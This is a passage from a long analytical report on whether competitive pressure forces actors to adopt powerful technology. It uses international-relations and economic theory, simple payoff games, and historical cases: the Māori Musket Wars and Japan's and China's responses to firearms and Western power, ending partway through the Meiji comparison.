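# Competitive Pressure to Develop Powerful Technology: Does "Develop or Die" Hold?

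## The claim and the conditions it depends on

The develop-or-die claim is that rivals who adopt an advantageous technology overtake any society, state or firm that declines it, so no one can decline it indefinitely. Military planners and business writers have long made this argument, and people who work on artificial intelligence have made it more recently. They use it partly to explain history, such as why nearly every state ended up with rifles and railways. They also use it to advise against hesitating, on the grounds that someone else will build the technology anyway and those who hesitate will only lose their position. The explanation could be right and the advice still bad if the conditions that ruined those who refused in the past no longer hold.

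In this report, an abstainer is an actor that could develop or adopt a technology but does not. Most of the theory about what happens to abstainers comes from international relations and the economics of firms.

### States under pressure, firms under selection

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the claim for states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, which in his field means only that no government stands above states. A state that falls behind cannot count on rescue, so each has to look after itself. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, credit Waltz with the idea that this puts states under "evolutionary pressure", meaning that they must keep raising their productivity and military strength to survive and thrive. Adopting new technology is one obvious way to do that.

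It is not quite clear whether the claim describes how states behave or how they should behave. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory is most valuable as a normative account of how the world should work, not of how it does. If he is right, the theory is guidance for a prudent state, and it remains open how many states are prudent and what happens to the others. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz himself granted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed, though he went on to ask what sort of change could alter the international system that deeply.

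Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made a similar argument about firms without assuming that anyone in them thinks clearly. Managers who face an uncertain future cannot know which action will bring the most profit. Alchian argued that this hardly matters, because firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, however their managers made decisions. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might think they had planned well when they were just lucky. If the petrol were moved to another road, the travellers stranded there would get going again, though none of them had changed course.

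If a new machine replaces the petrol, this becomes a develop-or-die story in which nobody decides that they must develop. But Alchian's test is *some* profit, not the greatest possible profit, and a firm earns it by being better than its actual competitors. He notes that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. So if no firm adopts a technology, none is threatened by it, and a whole industry can stay backward for a long time without any firm in it suffering. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how firms preserve and copy successful behaviour, and that weak competition exerts only weak selective pressure. The second objection matters more here because many firms and some states face little competition.

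Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, brought the military and economic strands together in 2015. He was defending a moderate form of technological determinism, the family of views that give technology itself a large part in shaping society. He proposed that military and economic competition confines societies to certain paths of development, and so limits which technologies they can refuse. On his account, historians who study one town or one decade may well be right that people there chose among technologies, but the room for choice shrinks across many societies and long periods. Applying only at that scale makes the claim more plausible but harder to use. Because it covers centuries, ten years of successful abstention cannot refute it, and it gives little help to a government that has to decide this year.

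### Pressure and ruin

The claim has a weak form, that competition raises the pressure to adopt a technology, and a strong form, that refusing to adopt it leads to ruin. It is easy to argue for the weak form and then draw conclusions that follow only from the strong one.

Milner and Solstad's own theory is a version of the weak form. New technology disrupts existing business, and the people who own the old equipment lobby against it. A government that faces no foreign threat can safely give in to them. When other states look threatening, giving in is riskier, so governments become more willing to allow the new technology. Milner and Solstad found support for this in two centuries of adoption data, but the theory can hold even if no slow adopter perishes.

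A technology can also become universal through selection, when those without it disappear, or through anticipation, when actors adopt it for fear of disappearing. Alchian gives an example of selection. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his labour force. The average firm may still end up with fewer workers for its capital, because the firms with many workers now have higher costs and some of them fail. Under anticipation, by contrast, every firm changes and none fails. Someone who sees only that every factory has the new machine cannot tell which of these happened. This matters a great deal to the strong form, because where everyone adopted out of fear, nobody found out whether the fear was justified. Imitation makes the cause even harder to identify, because it can spread a habit that was not necessary to anyone. Alchian observes that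 firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because copying spares managers from decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong.

"Die" could mean elimination or displacement. An actor is eliminated when it stops existing as an independent unit, through conquest, absorption or bankruptcy. It is displaced when it loses rank, territory or market share but survives, like a carmaker that slips from first place to fifth or a kingdom that loses a province. Displacement can be painful, and the distinction may not matter to the people in the lost province, but a displaced actor can still adopt the technology later.

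Developing a technology means creating it, while adopting means taking up one that already exists. Most countries do very little of the developing. Milner and Solstad cite figures that put about 84% of the world's research and development spending in 1995 in the seven largest industrialised countries, and estimates that foreign technology accounts for around 90% or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries. Most states therefore leave invention to others, and they evidently survive. A state that lets a rival invent a technology and buys it three years later goes without it for those three years. Whether it can withstand the delay depends on how quickly the rival can turn a lead into a conquest or a monopoly, and on whether anyone is willing to sell.

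### The five conditions

A party that refuses to develop a powerful technology will be ruined only if five conditions all hold: the technology gives a large advantage, a rival will get it, the rival will use it against the party that refused, that party has no other way to protect itself, and the parties have no enforceable agreement to hold back.

A small technological advantage need not drive rivals out of business. Suppose two bakeries both sell a loaf for $4 and make it for $3.50. One buys an oven that saves two cents a loaf, and cuts its price by two cents. The other matches the new price with its old oven and still makes 48 cents a loaf, so it is viable by Alchian's standard and can stay in business indefinitely. Real advantages are harder to estimate in advance, and the most conspicuous technology may not be the one that matters. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, write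 that the major theories of military innovation focus on fairly narrow developments such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, while the most profound military effects arguably come from general-purpose technologies like the steam engine, electricity and the computer. On that view, a state might safely forgo many particular weapons but still endanger itself by refusing a general-purpose technology such as electricity.

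Forgoing the advantage is harmless if no rival will get it. Suppose an island state decides against building long-range guns, and its only enemy has no foundry, no engineers and no friend who would supply a gun. However decisive the guns would be, the island gives up only the chance to dominate. But its rulers have to know that the enemy can't get the guns. If they wrongly believe it has a foundry, they will probably build. In a race, each actor speeds up because it believes another may get there first, and that belief can have this effect even when it is false.

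The claim also depends on the rival using the technology against those who lack it. Suppose a river town buys steam gunboats to clear pirates from the lower river, and the town upstream, which has traded with it peacefully for generations, buys none. The upstream town is now much weaker than its neighbour but no worse off. Threats count as hostile use too. Milner and Solstad write of states that fear attack *or coercion*, and a neighbour with a believable threat may get what it wants without firing. Among firms with the same customers, this condition is almost always met, since a cheaper product takes sales from the others whether or not anybody means them harm.

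Substitute protection is anything other than the refused technology that keeps the abstainer safe. For example, a mountain republic without bombers can survive beside a neighbor that has many and covets its mines if the republic has deep tunnels, anti-aircraft guns and a treaty with a third power that will fight for it. But the third power probably has bombers of its own. Abstaining under an ally's protection can therefore be sound for the republic without being possible for every state at once.

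An enforced agreement can let competitors hold back without losing to each other. Two fishing villages on one lake, for example, would each catch more for a few seasons by using dynamite. They agree not to, and give a warden the right to search the boats and burn any that carry it. Neither village then loses by holding back. Without the right to search, the same promise may be worth very little, because each village will wonder whether the other is using dynamite at night. Firms are subject to a state that can enforce agreements between them. States have to set up their own enforcement, which makes such agreements harder for them, though not impossible.

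The strong form therefore requires more than it seems to. If each of the five conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding in a particular case, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). But the conditions are surely not independent. An enormous advantage gives rivals more reason both to want the technology and to cheat on an agreement, so where the stakes are highest, the joint chance is probably higher than one in three. The conditions can also change, so the mountain republic would be in danger again if its ally lost interest.

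### Three games with numbers

One way to check this reasoning is with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each decide whether to hold back from a technology or adopt it, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to one player, and the other player faces the same payoffs.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | First game | Second game: dangerous technology | Third game: ally protects the abstainer |
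|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adopt | Hold back | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Hold back | Adopt | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Adopt | Adopt | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of the develop-or-die claim. If the rival holds back, a player gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If the rival adopts, the player gets 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Adopting is better either way, so both players adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

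However, this game supports less than it may seem to, because the weak form of the claim can be true where the strong form is false. If we change the 0 to 1.9, the player left behind ends up only slightly worse off than if it had adopted. Adopting is still better whatever the other player does, so both players still adopt. The incentive depends on the order of the payoffs, not on how much a player loses by refusing.

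An enforceable agreement changes the first game by fining adoption. With a fine above 1, adopting alone yields less than 3, and mutual restraint becomes stable because neither player gains by breaking it. With a fine above 2, holding back is the better choice even against a rival who adopts. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine must be twice as large to have the same effect, at least for players who judge a choice by its average payoff.

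In the second game, adopting alone gives a payoff of 2.5 because the technology is dangerous to whoever uses it. A player now does better to hold back if the rival holds back (3 against 2.5), but still does better to adopt if the rival adopts (2 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, and which one comes about depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and adopting is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above 0.8, so each player must be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back, even though neither wants to adopt first. Restraint in this game doesn't require a fine, but it does require good information about the rival.

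That high threshold helps to explain the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. For example, a state that wants only safety puts guns on a headland to guard its harbour, but the guns can also reach a neighbour's harbour across the strait. The neighbour also wants only safety, but it cannot be certain what the guns are for. Its confidence in the first state drops from 90% to 70%, and it arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In the first game, each player would adopt even if it knew the other's intentions, so the outcome does not depend on this kind of misunderstanding.

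The third game has the payoffs of the first, except that the player left behind gets 2.5 because an ally protects it. Abstaining now pays more against a rival who adopts (2.5 versus 2), while adopting still pays more against a rival who abstains (4 versus 3). In each stable outcome, one player adopts and the other abstains. The abstainer has suffered displacement, since it has less than its rival and less than it would have had under mutual restraint, but it is better off than if it had also adopted. If only one player has an ally, the only stable outcome is that the unprotected player adopts, whatever it expects of the other, and the protected one abstains.

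These games are played once and both sides know the payoffs, which is seldom true of real technologies. Models of races that unfold over time drop some of these simplifications. The sizes of the payoffs are also invented. But the games do show that a rival's adoption is not by itself a reason to adopt, because it is a reason to adopt in the first two games and a reason not to in the third.

### The missing survivors

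People remember the famous cases because a rival overtook someone. A society that declined a weapon and then went on much as before gives chroniclers little to write about, so the examples that come readily to mind will overrepresent societies that were ruined.

Alchian warned about the opposite mistake, reading skill into the survival of old firms. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the scores are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Someone who saw only those pairs would look for a skill that explained their survival. Alchian's rule is that one can infer nothing from the survivors without knowing how many started.

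Counting only the societies that fell exaggerates the danger of refusing a weapon. Suppose forty societies declined some weapon and rivals conquered ten of them. If the surviving records cover only those ten, refusal appears to have led to conquest every time, when the true rate was one in four. That rate also means little without the rate for societies that adopted the weapon. If rivals conquered a quarter of those too, refusing the weapon made no difference to a society's chances of being conquered.

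So researchers have to look for actors that survived without developing the technology, and check whether a rival threatened them. An abstainer that no rival ever threatened is poor evidence against the claim, because the claim does not imply that such an actor would fall. A survivor with a capable and hostile neighbour is much stronger evidence, especially if researchers can find out why the neighbour stayed away.

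## Muskets among the Māori tribes, 1807–1840

Before European ships brought guns to New Zealand, its Māori tribes fought hand to hand with clubs and spears of wood, stone and bone. The tribes were independent of one another, a condition close to Waltz's anarchy. From about 1807 to the 1840s, they fought one another with muskets in a series of conflicts that historians usually call the Musket Wars.

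### From Moremonui to Lake Rotorua

The side with guns lost the first battle. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, marched against their neighbours Ngāti Whātua with a few muskets. According to *The Musket Wars*, a history programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Ngāti Whātua and an allied tribe surprised them during a meal at Moremonui. As the Ngāpuhi men raised their guns, the Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga ordered his warriors to drop to the ground, and the shots went over their heads. His men closed in before Ngāpuhi could reload. Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, adds that two brothers of the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika died there. Hongi hid in a swamp and escaped.

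Although muskets had performed poorly that day, Hongi and his wife Turikātuku, his closest adviser, decided that Ngāpuhi needed far more of them.

This took more than a decade. In *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, Bentley (1997) found from missionary journals that Ngāpuhi meanwhile fired their muskets mainly to greet visitors, salute ships and honour dead chiefs. Several conservative chiefs objected that muskets did not kill enough people. Most of the muskets were cheap "trade guns" that Birmingham workshops assembled, often from parts the army had rejected. Even the standard British army musket was accurate only to about 75 metres and misfired about three times in ten, and the trade guns were worse.

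But poor guns could still terrify people who had never faced them. In 1818 the Ngāpuhi chiefs Hongi and Te Morenga led separate expeditions down the east coast and reputedly brought home about 2,000 prisoners. Te Morenga's 800 men had 35 muskets. A veteran of an 1819 raid near Cook Strait, whom Bentley quotes, remembered the attackers having only four. The defenders climbed their fighting towers to throw stones and pull faces, and three marksmen shot them down. The remaining defenders took the noise and smoke for the work of a god and stopped resisting.

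Hongi sailed to England in 1820 with the missionary Thomas Kendall. He worked with Cambridge scholars on a Māori dictionary and met George IV, who gave him a suit of armour. He also wanted guns, partly because of enemy tribes and partly because of rivals in the north. Bentley writes that Hongi had fallen behind Te Morenga and another rival chief there, and that he told a British officer he would die if he did not make the voyage. On the way home in 1821 he collected about 300 muskets in Sydney. British visitors had estimated that there were 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands, Ngāpuhi's main harbour, in 1820. Estimates for 1821 ranged from 1,000 to 2,000.

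Tribes with few guns suffered their worst defeats over the next three years. At Tāmaki, now Auckland, Ngāti Pāoa had about 100 muskets in 1821 against Hongi's 1,000. In 1822 he attacked Mātakitaki, a group of forts where about 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes were sheltering. They panicked under the gunfire, a bridge collapsed as they fled, and up to 1,500 died, according to RNZ. In 1823 he defeated Te Arawa, who reputedly owned a single musket, on an island in Lake Rotorua.

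At Tāmaki and Rotorua the defenders charged through the gunfire and drove Ngāpuhi back, much as Murupaenga's men had done. Hongi recovered by leading his men forward in a wedge, an old Māori formation. His musketeers stepped out to shoot and withdrew into the wedge when the enemy charged. So Ngāpuhi's advantage now came from having many guns and a way to protect the men reloading them, rather than from surprise. In 1825 Ngāpuhi also defeated Ngāti Whātua, the victors of Moremonui, and by 1826 had killed Murupaenga.

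### Captives, potatoes and flax

European visitors in the eighteenth century reported that Māori took few captives in war, while those in the early nineteenth reported large numbers. Petrie's *Outcasts of the Gods?* describes two explanations from the anthropologist Andrew Vayda, that muskets had arrived and that captives had become valuable because they could produce goods for overseas trade.

Muskets and captive labour reinforced each other. By custom, only men could cultivate the sweet potato, which limited how long they could be away fighting. Women and captives could grow the European potato, which also yielded more food per hectare. Captives also scraped the leaves of native flax to extract a fibre that Europeans made into rope. Traders exchanged muskets for potatoes and flax, and war parties with more muskets brought home more captives. Between 1818 and 1824, Ngāpuhi accepted only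 guns and ammunition for their goods. Traders also bought preserved human heads, at one stage offering one musket for two heads, and RNZ reports that captors tattooed and killed hundreds of people to supply this trade.

The loop had limits. Petrie cites the archaeologist Atholl Anderson, who found little evidence of slavery in the far south, where people did little gardening and had no work for a large captive labour force. She also warns against imagining captives' lives as like those on American plantations, since their circumstances varied widely and some married into the tribes that had taken them. The loop also depended on raiding poorly armed people, who became scarcer as traders sold guns to other tribes.

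Bentley collected prices from traders, missionaries and travellers:

| Year | Place | Price of one musket |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | North Cape | 8 pigs and 120 baskets of potatoes |
| 1820 | Bay of Islands | 10 large pigs |
| 1827 | Bay of Islands | 10 large pigs or 120 baskets of potatoes |
| 1832 | Kāwhia | 784 lb of flax |
| Early 1830s | Hokianga | Half a ton of flax, plus a quarter of a ton for ammunition |
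| 1836 | Thames | About 900 lb of flax |

Other accounts give higher prices. Keane reports a price of 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs in 1820, and RNZ reports up to 25 pigs. William Pember Reeves's history *The Long White Cloud*, in the NZETC online collection, values an old army musket at three tons of scraped flax, several times what Bentley's witnesses reported. Differences in quality probably explain some of the spread, because the flax prices in the table are for better guns. Prices also varied by location. They were low and steady at the Bay of Islands, where most ships called, but high for the southern tribes, who were hurrying to catch up in the early 1830s.

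Pole's *Flax/Harakeke*, citing a 1970 article by the historian Dorothy Urlich, reports that Kapiti Island alone sent 102 tons of flax to Sydney in 1830, worth about 255 muskets. This was about an eighth of the country's flax exports, so at that rate the whole year's exports would have bought around 2,000 guns. Sydney merchants shipped 2,120 muskets to New Zealand between January and mid-August of that year, though Māori paid for some of them with pork, potatoes and timber. In 1831 guns and related goods made up about two-thirds of the value of Sydney's exports to Māori. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) uses shipping records to count more than 18,000 muskets that reached New Zealand during the 1830s.

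The effort to get muskets harmed people's health as well as taking their labour. The missionary George Clarke wrote in 1825 that a man would "labour hard and fare hard for many months" to get a musket, and that some would prostitute their children to diseased sailors for one. Missionaries had reasons to portray Māori life as bleak, so Clarke may have exaggerated how common this was. Pole believes that the flax trade led to poor nutrition and health, but cites no source. The heaviest work eventually ended. Keane describes a stage at which a tribe had enough guns and could return to normal production, although it still needed powder, lead and repairs, according to Te Papa's *War, migration, and change*.

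### How tribes with few guns survived

Hongi seldom occupied the land of the people he defeated. He fought for prestige and for *utu*, the repayment that restores balance after an injury, and this made peace settlements possible. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking Waikato women, and Hongi's niece married a brother of the Waikato leader Te Wherowhero, which sealed a peace between their kin groups.

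Ngāpuhi made another peace after raiding Tauranga in 1820. They had captured the wife and children of a local man, Te Waru, who crept up to their camp and disarmed a Ngāpuhi chief. He handed the chief his own weapons and asked him to lead him into the camp as a bound prisoner, where he begged for his family. Ngāpuhi let them go, and Te Morenga gave him a musket as a sign of peace. On the east coast, the Ngāpuhi chief Te Wera made peace with Ngāti Kahungunu, settled at Māhia and helped to defend them.

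Many others fled, and the Auckland area stood almost empty from 1825 to 1835. Ngāti Toa, who lived at Kāwhia on the west coast, had some muskets by 1815 but at first did not use them, according to *The Musket Wars*, an army museum booklet (Stockley 2020). Waikato tribes drove them out in 1821. The Ngāti Toa chief, Te Rauparaha, kept the pursuers off by dressing his people in red and spreading a rumour that a Ngāpuhi war party in red was nearby. He led his people south to Kapiti, where they could trade with passing ships for muskets, and from there he conquered much of the South Island. In the terms of section 1, Ngāti Toa were displaced and adopted muskets later. They then displaced others, until the southern tribe Ngāi Tahu bought muskets from whalers and halted them.

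Tribes also rebuilt their forts. The traditional fort, or *pā*, had high towers and gaps in its walls for spears, and musketeers could shoot at people on the towers and through the gaps. The new "gunfighter" *pā* had no towers. A light outer fence slowed attackers at close range while defenders fired through a stronger inner fence from a trench behind it. Later builders angled the walls so that defenders could shoot along them, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden musket balls. Women and children could reload muskets in the trench, so the firing hardly paused. These forts worked only for defenders who had muskets.

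By 1830 Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa had a musket for every warrior. Two tribes of the Thames and Tauranga districts reached that point in 1831, Waikato in 1832, and most of the North Island by about 1835. Raiding had become much less rewarding by then. Other tribes defeated Ngāpuhi expeditions in 1828, 1831 and 1832. The trader Joel Polack observed that people had less to fear from each other now that their strength was equal, and the historian James Belich also argues that the wars ended because everyone had muskets and potatoes. Hongi's death in 1828, truces brokered by missionaries, and the tribes' exhaustion from disease and long campaigns also helped end the wars.

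### The Moriori

The Moriori, who descended from mainland Māori, lived on the Chatham Islands, far to the east. According to Stockley, one of their chiefs, Nunuku-Whenua, had forbidden killing because a war could ruin such a small population. They could settle quarrels by ritual combat, but not by bloodshed.

Waikato attacks had driven two mainland tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from their homes in Taranaki, on the west coast. In 1835 about 500 of them sailed to the Chathams in a European ship, taking guns and seed potatoes. The Moriori met to discuss whether to resist and decided to keep Nunuku's law even if it meant their destruction. The invaders killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved many of the rest. Within 30 years only 101 remained.

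The destruction of the Moriori is the clearest elimination of the period, and it followed from restraint. It is less clear that it followed from refusing a technology, because the Moriori refused to kill by any means, and fighting back with clubs would have broken their law against killing as surely as fighting with muskets. The law had kept the peace because all the Moriori obeyed it and the sea kept out people who did not, until a ship brought the invaders.

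### The toll and its causes

Nobody counted the dead at the time. Keane estimates about 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes. NZHistory, a government history site, puts the population at perhaps 100,000, so about one person in five would have died. Stockley gives up to 40,000 deaths in a population of 120,000, or up to one in three. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths.

The historian Angela Ballara, in her book *Taua* (2003), rejects the highest death tolls. A review of *Taua* in New Zealand Books, by the Māori studies scholar Rawiri Taonui, gives two of her examples. Writers inflated 300 to 500 deaths at Kaiapoi to more than 1,400, and 60 at Te Totara to 1,000. They also assumed that people had abandoned their land for good when they had left temporarily to take refuge, as was customary in wartime. Even the lower tolls include deaths from European diseases that arrived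 during the same decades. RNZ estimates that the wars killed, injured, enslaved or uprooted about 50,000 people. If 20,000 of them died, about 30,000 survived injury, captivity or exile.

Ballara also doubts that muskets caused the wars. She argues that warfare was already part of Māori politics, as the last resort when peacemaking failed, and that most of these wars grew out of older quarrels that tribes would have fought over anyway. Long-distance expeditions were not new either, and at least two tribes with few muskets mounted them. Still, she thinks guns "certainly had an accelerating effect" (quoted in newzealandwars.co.nz's *The Earlier Musket Wars*).

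Ballara and Belich both consider the potato a more important cause of the bloodshed than the musket, because surplus potatoes fed war parties on long campaigns. Te Ara's *Valuable introductions* objects that warriors could carry only limited amounts on distant raids. The effects of the two are also hard to separate, because tribes used potatoes to buy muskets.

Taonui replies that Ballara underrates the effect of only one side having guns, and he cites the high prices Māori paid as evidence of how much they valued the guns. Those prices reflect what buyers expected, and the buyers could have been mistaken. The sequence of battles is better evidence. Ngāpuhi lost with a few muskets, won for several years with hundreds against enemies who had few, and began to lose once those enemies had caught up. The custom of *utu* does not explain this pattern, since it was in force throughout.

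Yet if Ballara is right that the quarrels existed before the guns, the develop-or-die claim is stronger here in one respect. A tribe without guns would already have had enemies with a reason to attack it, even if it provoked no one.

### How far the five conditions held

Muskets gave a tribe a large advantage, but only while it had many and its rivals had few. For Ngāpuhi this lasted from about 1818 to the mid-1820s. Rivals were certain to get muskets eventually, because traders sold them to anyone with pigs or flax. Even the Royal Navy's HMS *Buffalo* exchanged 230 guns for timber in 1834. The authorities in Sydney could have restricted the supply more easily than any chief, but Bentley writes that they were unwilling to hinder such a profitable trade.

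The tribes had no way to enforce a ban among themselves, though they could hold back in a particular fight. In 1819 Hongi's northern Ngāpuhi fought Te Morenga's southern Ngāpuhi, and neither side used its muskets. Keane explains that they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Neither leader showed the same restraint towards other tribes.

Substitutes for muskets saved many people, but they were unreliable. A marriage or a gift worked if the stronger side wanted peace. Fleeing worked for people who had somewhere to go, but they often became a danger to those already living there.

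All five conditions therefore held for many tribes for several years, and those tribes suffered terribly for having few guns. But few of them had chosen this. Ngāpuhi held a near monopoly on the early trade because ships preferred their harbour, and most tribes without muskets in 1821 were willing to buy them but had little access to traders. The wars are good evidence of what could happen to people who lacked the weapon, but weaker evidence about people who chose not to acquire it.

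Muskets also spread more because tribes feared attack or had suffered it than because tribes without muskets disappeared, so anticipation explains more of the spread than selection does. Waikato, for example, lost perhaps 1,500 people at the Mātakitaki fort in 1822, but six years later Te Wherowhero, who had escaped from the fort, was leading successful raids into the north.

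## Japan and China between firearms and Western power, 1543–1895

Japan's rulers in the seventeenth century came much closer to controlling the supply of firearms than the Māori chiefs, who could not stop traders from selling muskets to their rivals. For about 200 years Japan fell behind Europe in firearms without suffering for it. Then Western warships arrived in the 1850s. China had faced them a decade earlier, and the two countries responded so differently that by 1895 Japan, long the weaker of the two, had beaten China on land and at sea.

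### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to the small southern island of Tanegashima in 1543. These were matchlocks, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, local smiths were soon making them by the thousands and improving the design. Japan's feudal lords had been fighting each other for generations, so there were plenty of buyers. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified the country late in the century, and the Tokugawa family ruled it as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868.

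Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this period famous among people who hope to abolish weapons. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and lived almost entirely without them for more than two centuries. He attributed much of this to the pride of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who resented a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. If Perrin was right, Japan is about the best counterexample to the develop-or-die claim, because it gave up a superior weapon and came to no harm for 200 years.

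Most historians of Japan think he was wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarizes what Japanese historians have found in archives since the 1980s. Hideyoshi did order peasants in 1588 to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. But a later article of the same order mentioned only swords, and officials used the order mainly to distinguish the samurai, who could wear a long and a short sword in public, from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for shooting boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. In the Matsumoto domain they owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, when the local samurai had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. After a rebellion in 1637–38, in which both sides used guns, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The government dismissed him for failing to prevent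 the rebellion, and his successor gave the guns back.

Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, similarly concludes that people in the countryside around Edo, now Tokyo, thought of guns as farm tools for most of the period. They came to see guns as weapons again only in the 1840s, when villagers grew afraid of outlaws and masterless samurai.

There was surprisingly little shooting for so many guns, partly because people feared punishment. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other. Villagers who rose against their lord fired guns as signals, and a lord who shot at his villagers risked losing his right to rule in their eyes. This resembles the dangerous-technology game in section 1, where each player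 prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Villages also vetted gun owners. One village refused a man's request to keep his gun for another year because it considered him selfish.

These findings are still consistent with a narrower version of Perrin's thesis, that Japan kept its guns but declined the next generation of them. Western gunsmiths moved on to newer designs, while the matchlock remained Japan's main firearm for more than three centuries. About a hundred years after the first matchlocks arrived, Dutch traders offered the shogun flintlock pistols, which strike their own spark, but by Perrin's account he was not interested. Innovation did not stop altogether. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how smiths at Kunitomo, one of the main centres, made barrels lighter and narrower and began to use screws in their locks. Declining the flintlock still counts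 as abstaining because it was available, though it is much less dramatic than a return to the sword.

### Peace or policy

Many historians think that guns stopped improving because the lords had no enemies left and so didn't need better ones. The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes two of them in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Peter Lorge writes that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman writes that guns went out of style because war ended.

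Alexander Astroth disagrees. In a passage that lupusyonderboy also quotes, he argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of firearms to keep them from the lords. From 1607 it made gunsmiths move to the town of Nagahama and get government approval for every order. A commissioner approved almost no orders except the shogun's, and the shogun paid the smiths whether they worked or not. By the eighteenth century, his standing order was for 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, an average of roughly 140 a year.

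Some evidence for Astroth's argument comes from what lords did when they could evade the controls. The lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works on his own land. He probably would not have done this if peace had made guns irrelevant. But the controls failed to stop him, which counts against a strong version of Astroth's argument.

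I think the two explanations are compatible, though Astroth presents his as an alternative. The shogunate was able to restrict guns because it had already defeated its rivals at home. It held hostages from the lords' families, limited their castles and placed loyal lords among those it distrusted. It could also restrict guns safely because no foreign army was likely to invade.

The timing also fits, because coastal lords began casting cannon and buying firearms again when foreign warships appeared in the nineteenth century. The expense strained their finances.

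Inside Japan, then, the shogun largely enforced restraint. European rivals had better guns throughout, but for two centuries nobody came to use them against Japan, so the condition of hostile use was not met. The shoguns admitted only Chinese and Dutch ships, and only at Nagasaki. They kept this up with little trouble until the 1850s, more because foreign powers had other priorities than because Japan's defences were strong.

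### The Western challenge

Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 with a small expeditionary force. China gave up Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and other ports to foreign trade. Later treaties exempted foreigners from Chinese law and took away China's right to set its own tariffs. Britain, now joined by France, beat China again in a war of 1856–60. In 1858 China ceded about 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid fighting on two fronts. Meanwhile, the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64) spread across the south.

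Japanese leaders understood what China's defeat meant for them. But according to *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025), little changed for a decade because the lords disagreed about how to respond and money was short. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. The shogunate gave in and soon signed treaties much like China's. Western ships then bombarded two of the strongest domains, Satsuma in 1863 and Chōshū in 1864. The shogunate hired French instructors in 1866, but they trained only 250 men. Two years later Satsuma, Chōshū and two other domains overthrew it in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new rulers began copying the West, though they had promised to expel Westerners.

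China had already started its own programme, the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861–95. The table compares it with Japan's, based on Haym and Motin and on *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018).

| | Meiji Japan | Self-Strengthening China |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | National conscript army from 1873, on French and German models; navy on the British model | Provincial arsenals and shipyards, military and naval academies, northern and southern fleets |
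| Taxes | One national land tax | Provinces collected and kept much of a new tax on goods in transit |
| Education | Compulsory schooling; students sent to foreign universities | Foreign-language schools in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou |
| Industry and transport | State-led national railway network | Mines, ironworks, cotton mills, steamship companies, telegraphs and a few railways |
| Government | Abolished the domains and the samurai's stipends | Left the old institutions largely in place |

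Ordinary people resisted in both countries. Some Japanese farmers believed the government was drawing blood from its subjects and sending it down the telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. Revolts against the new taxes, schools and conscription drew as many as 100,000 people. The government crushed them and executed the ringleaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of land value and compulsory schooling from eight years to three. In 1877 it defeated a rebellion of disaffected samurai from Satsuma. That year, China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong, was dismantled amid local unrest.

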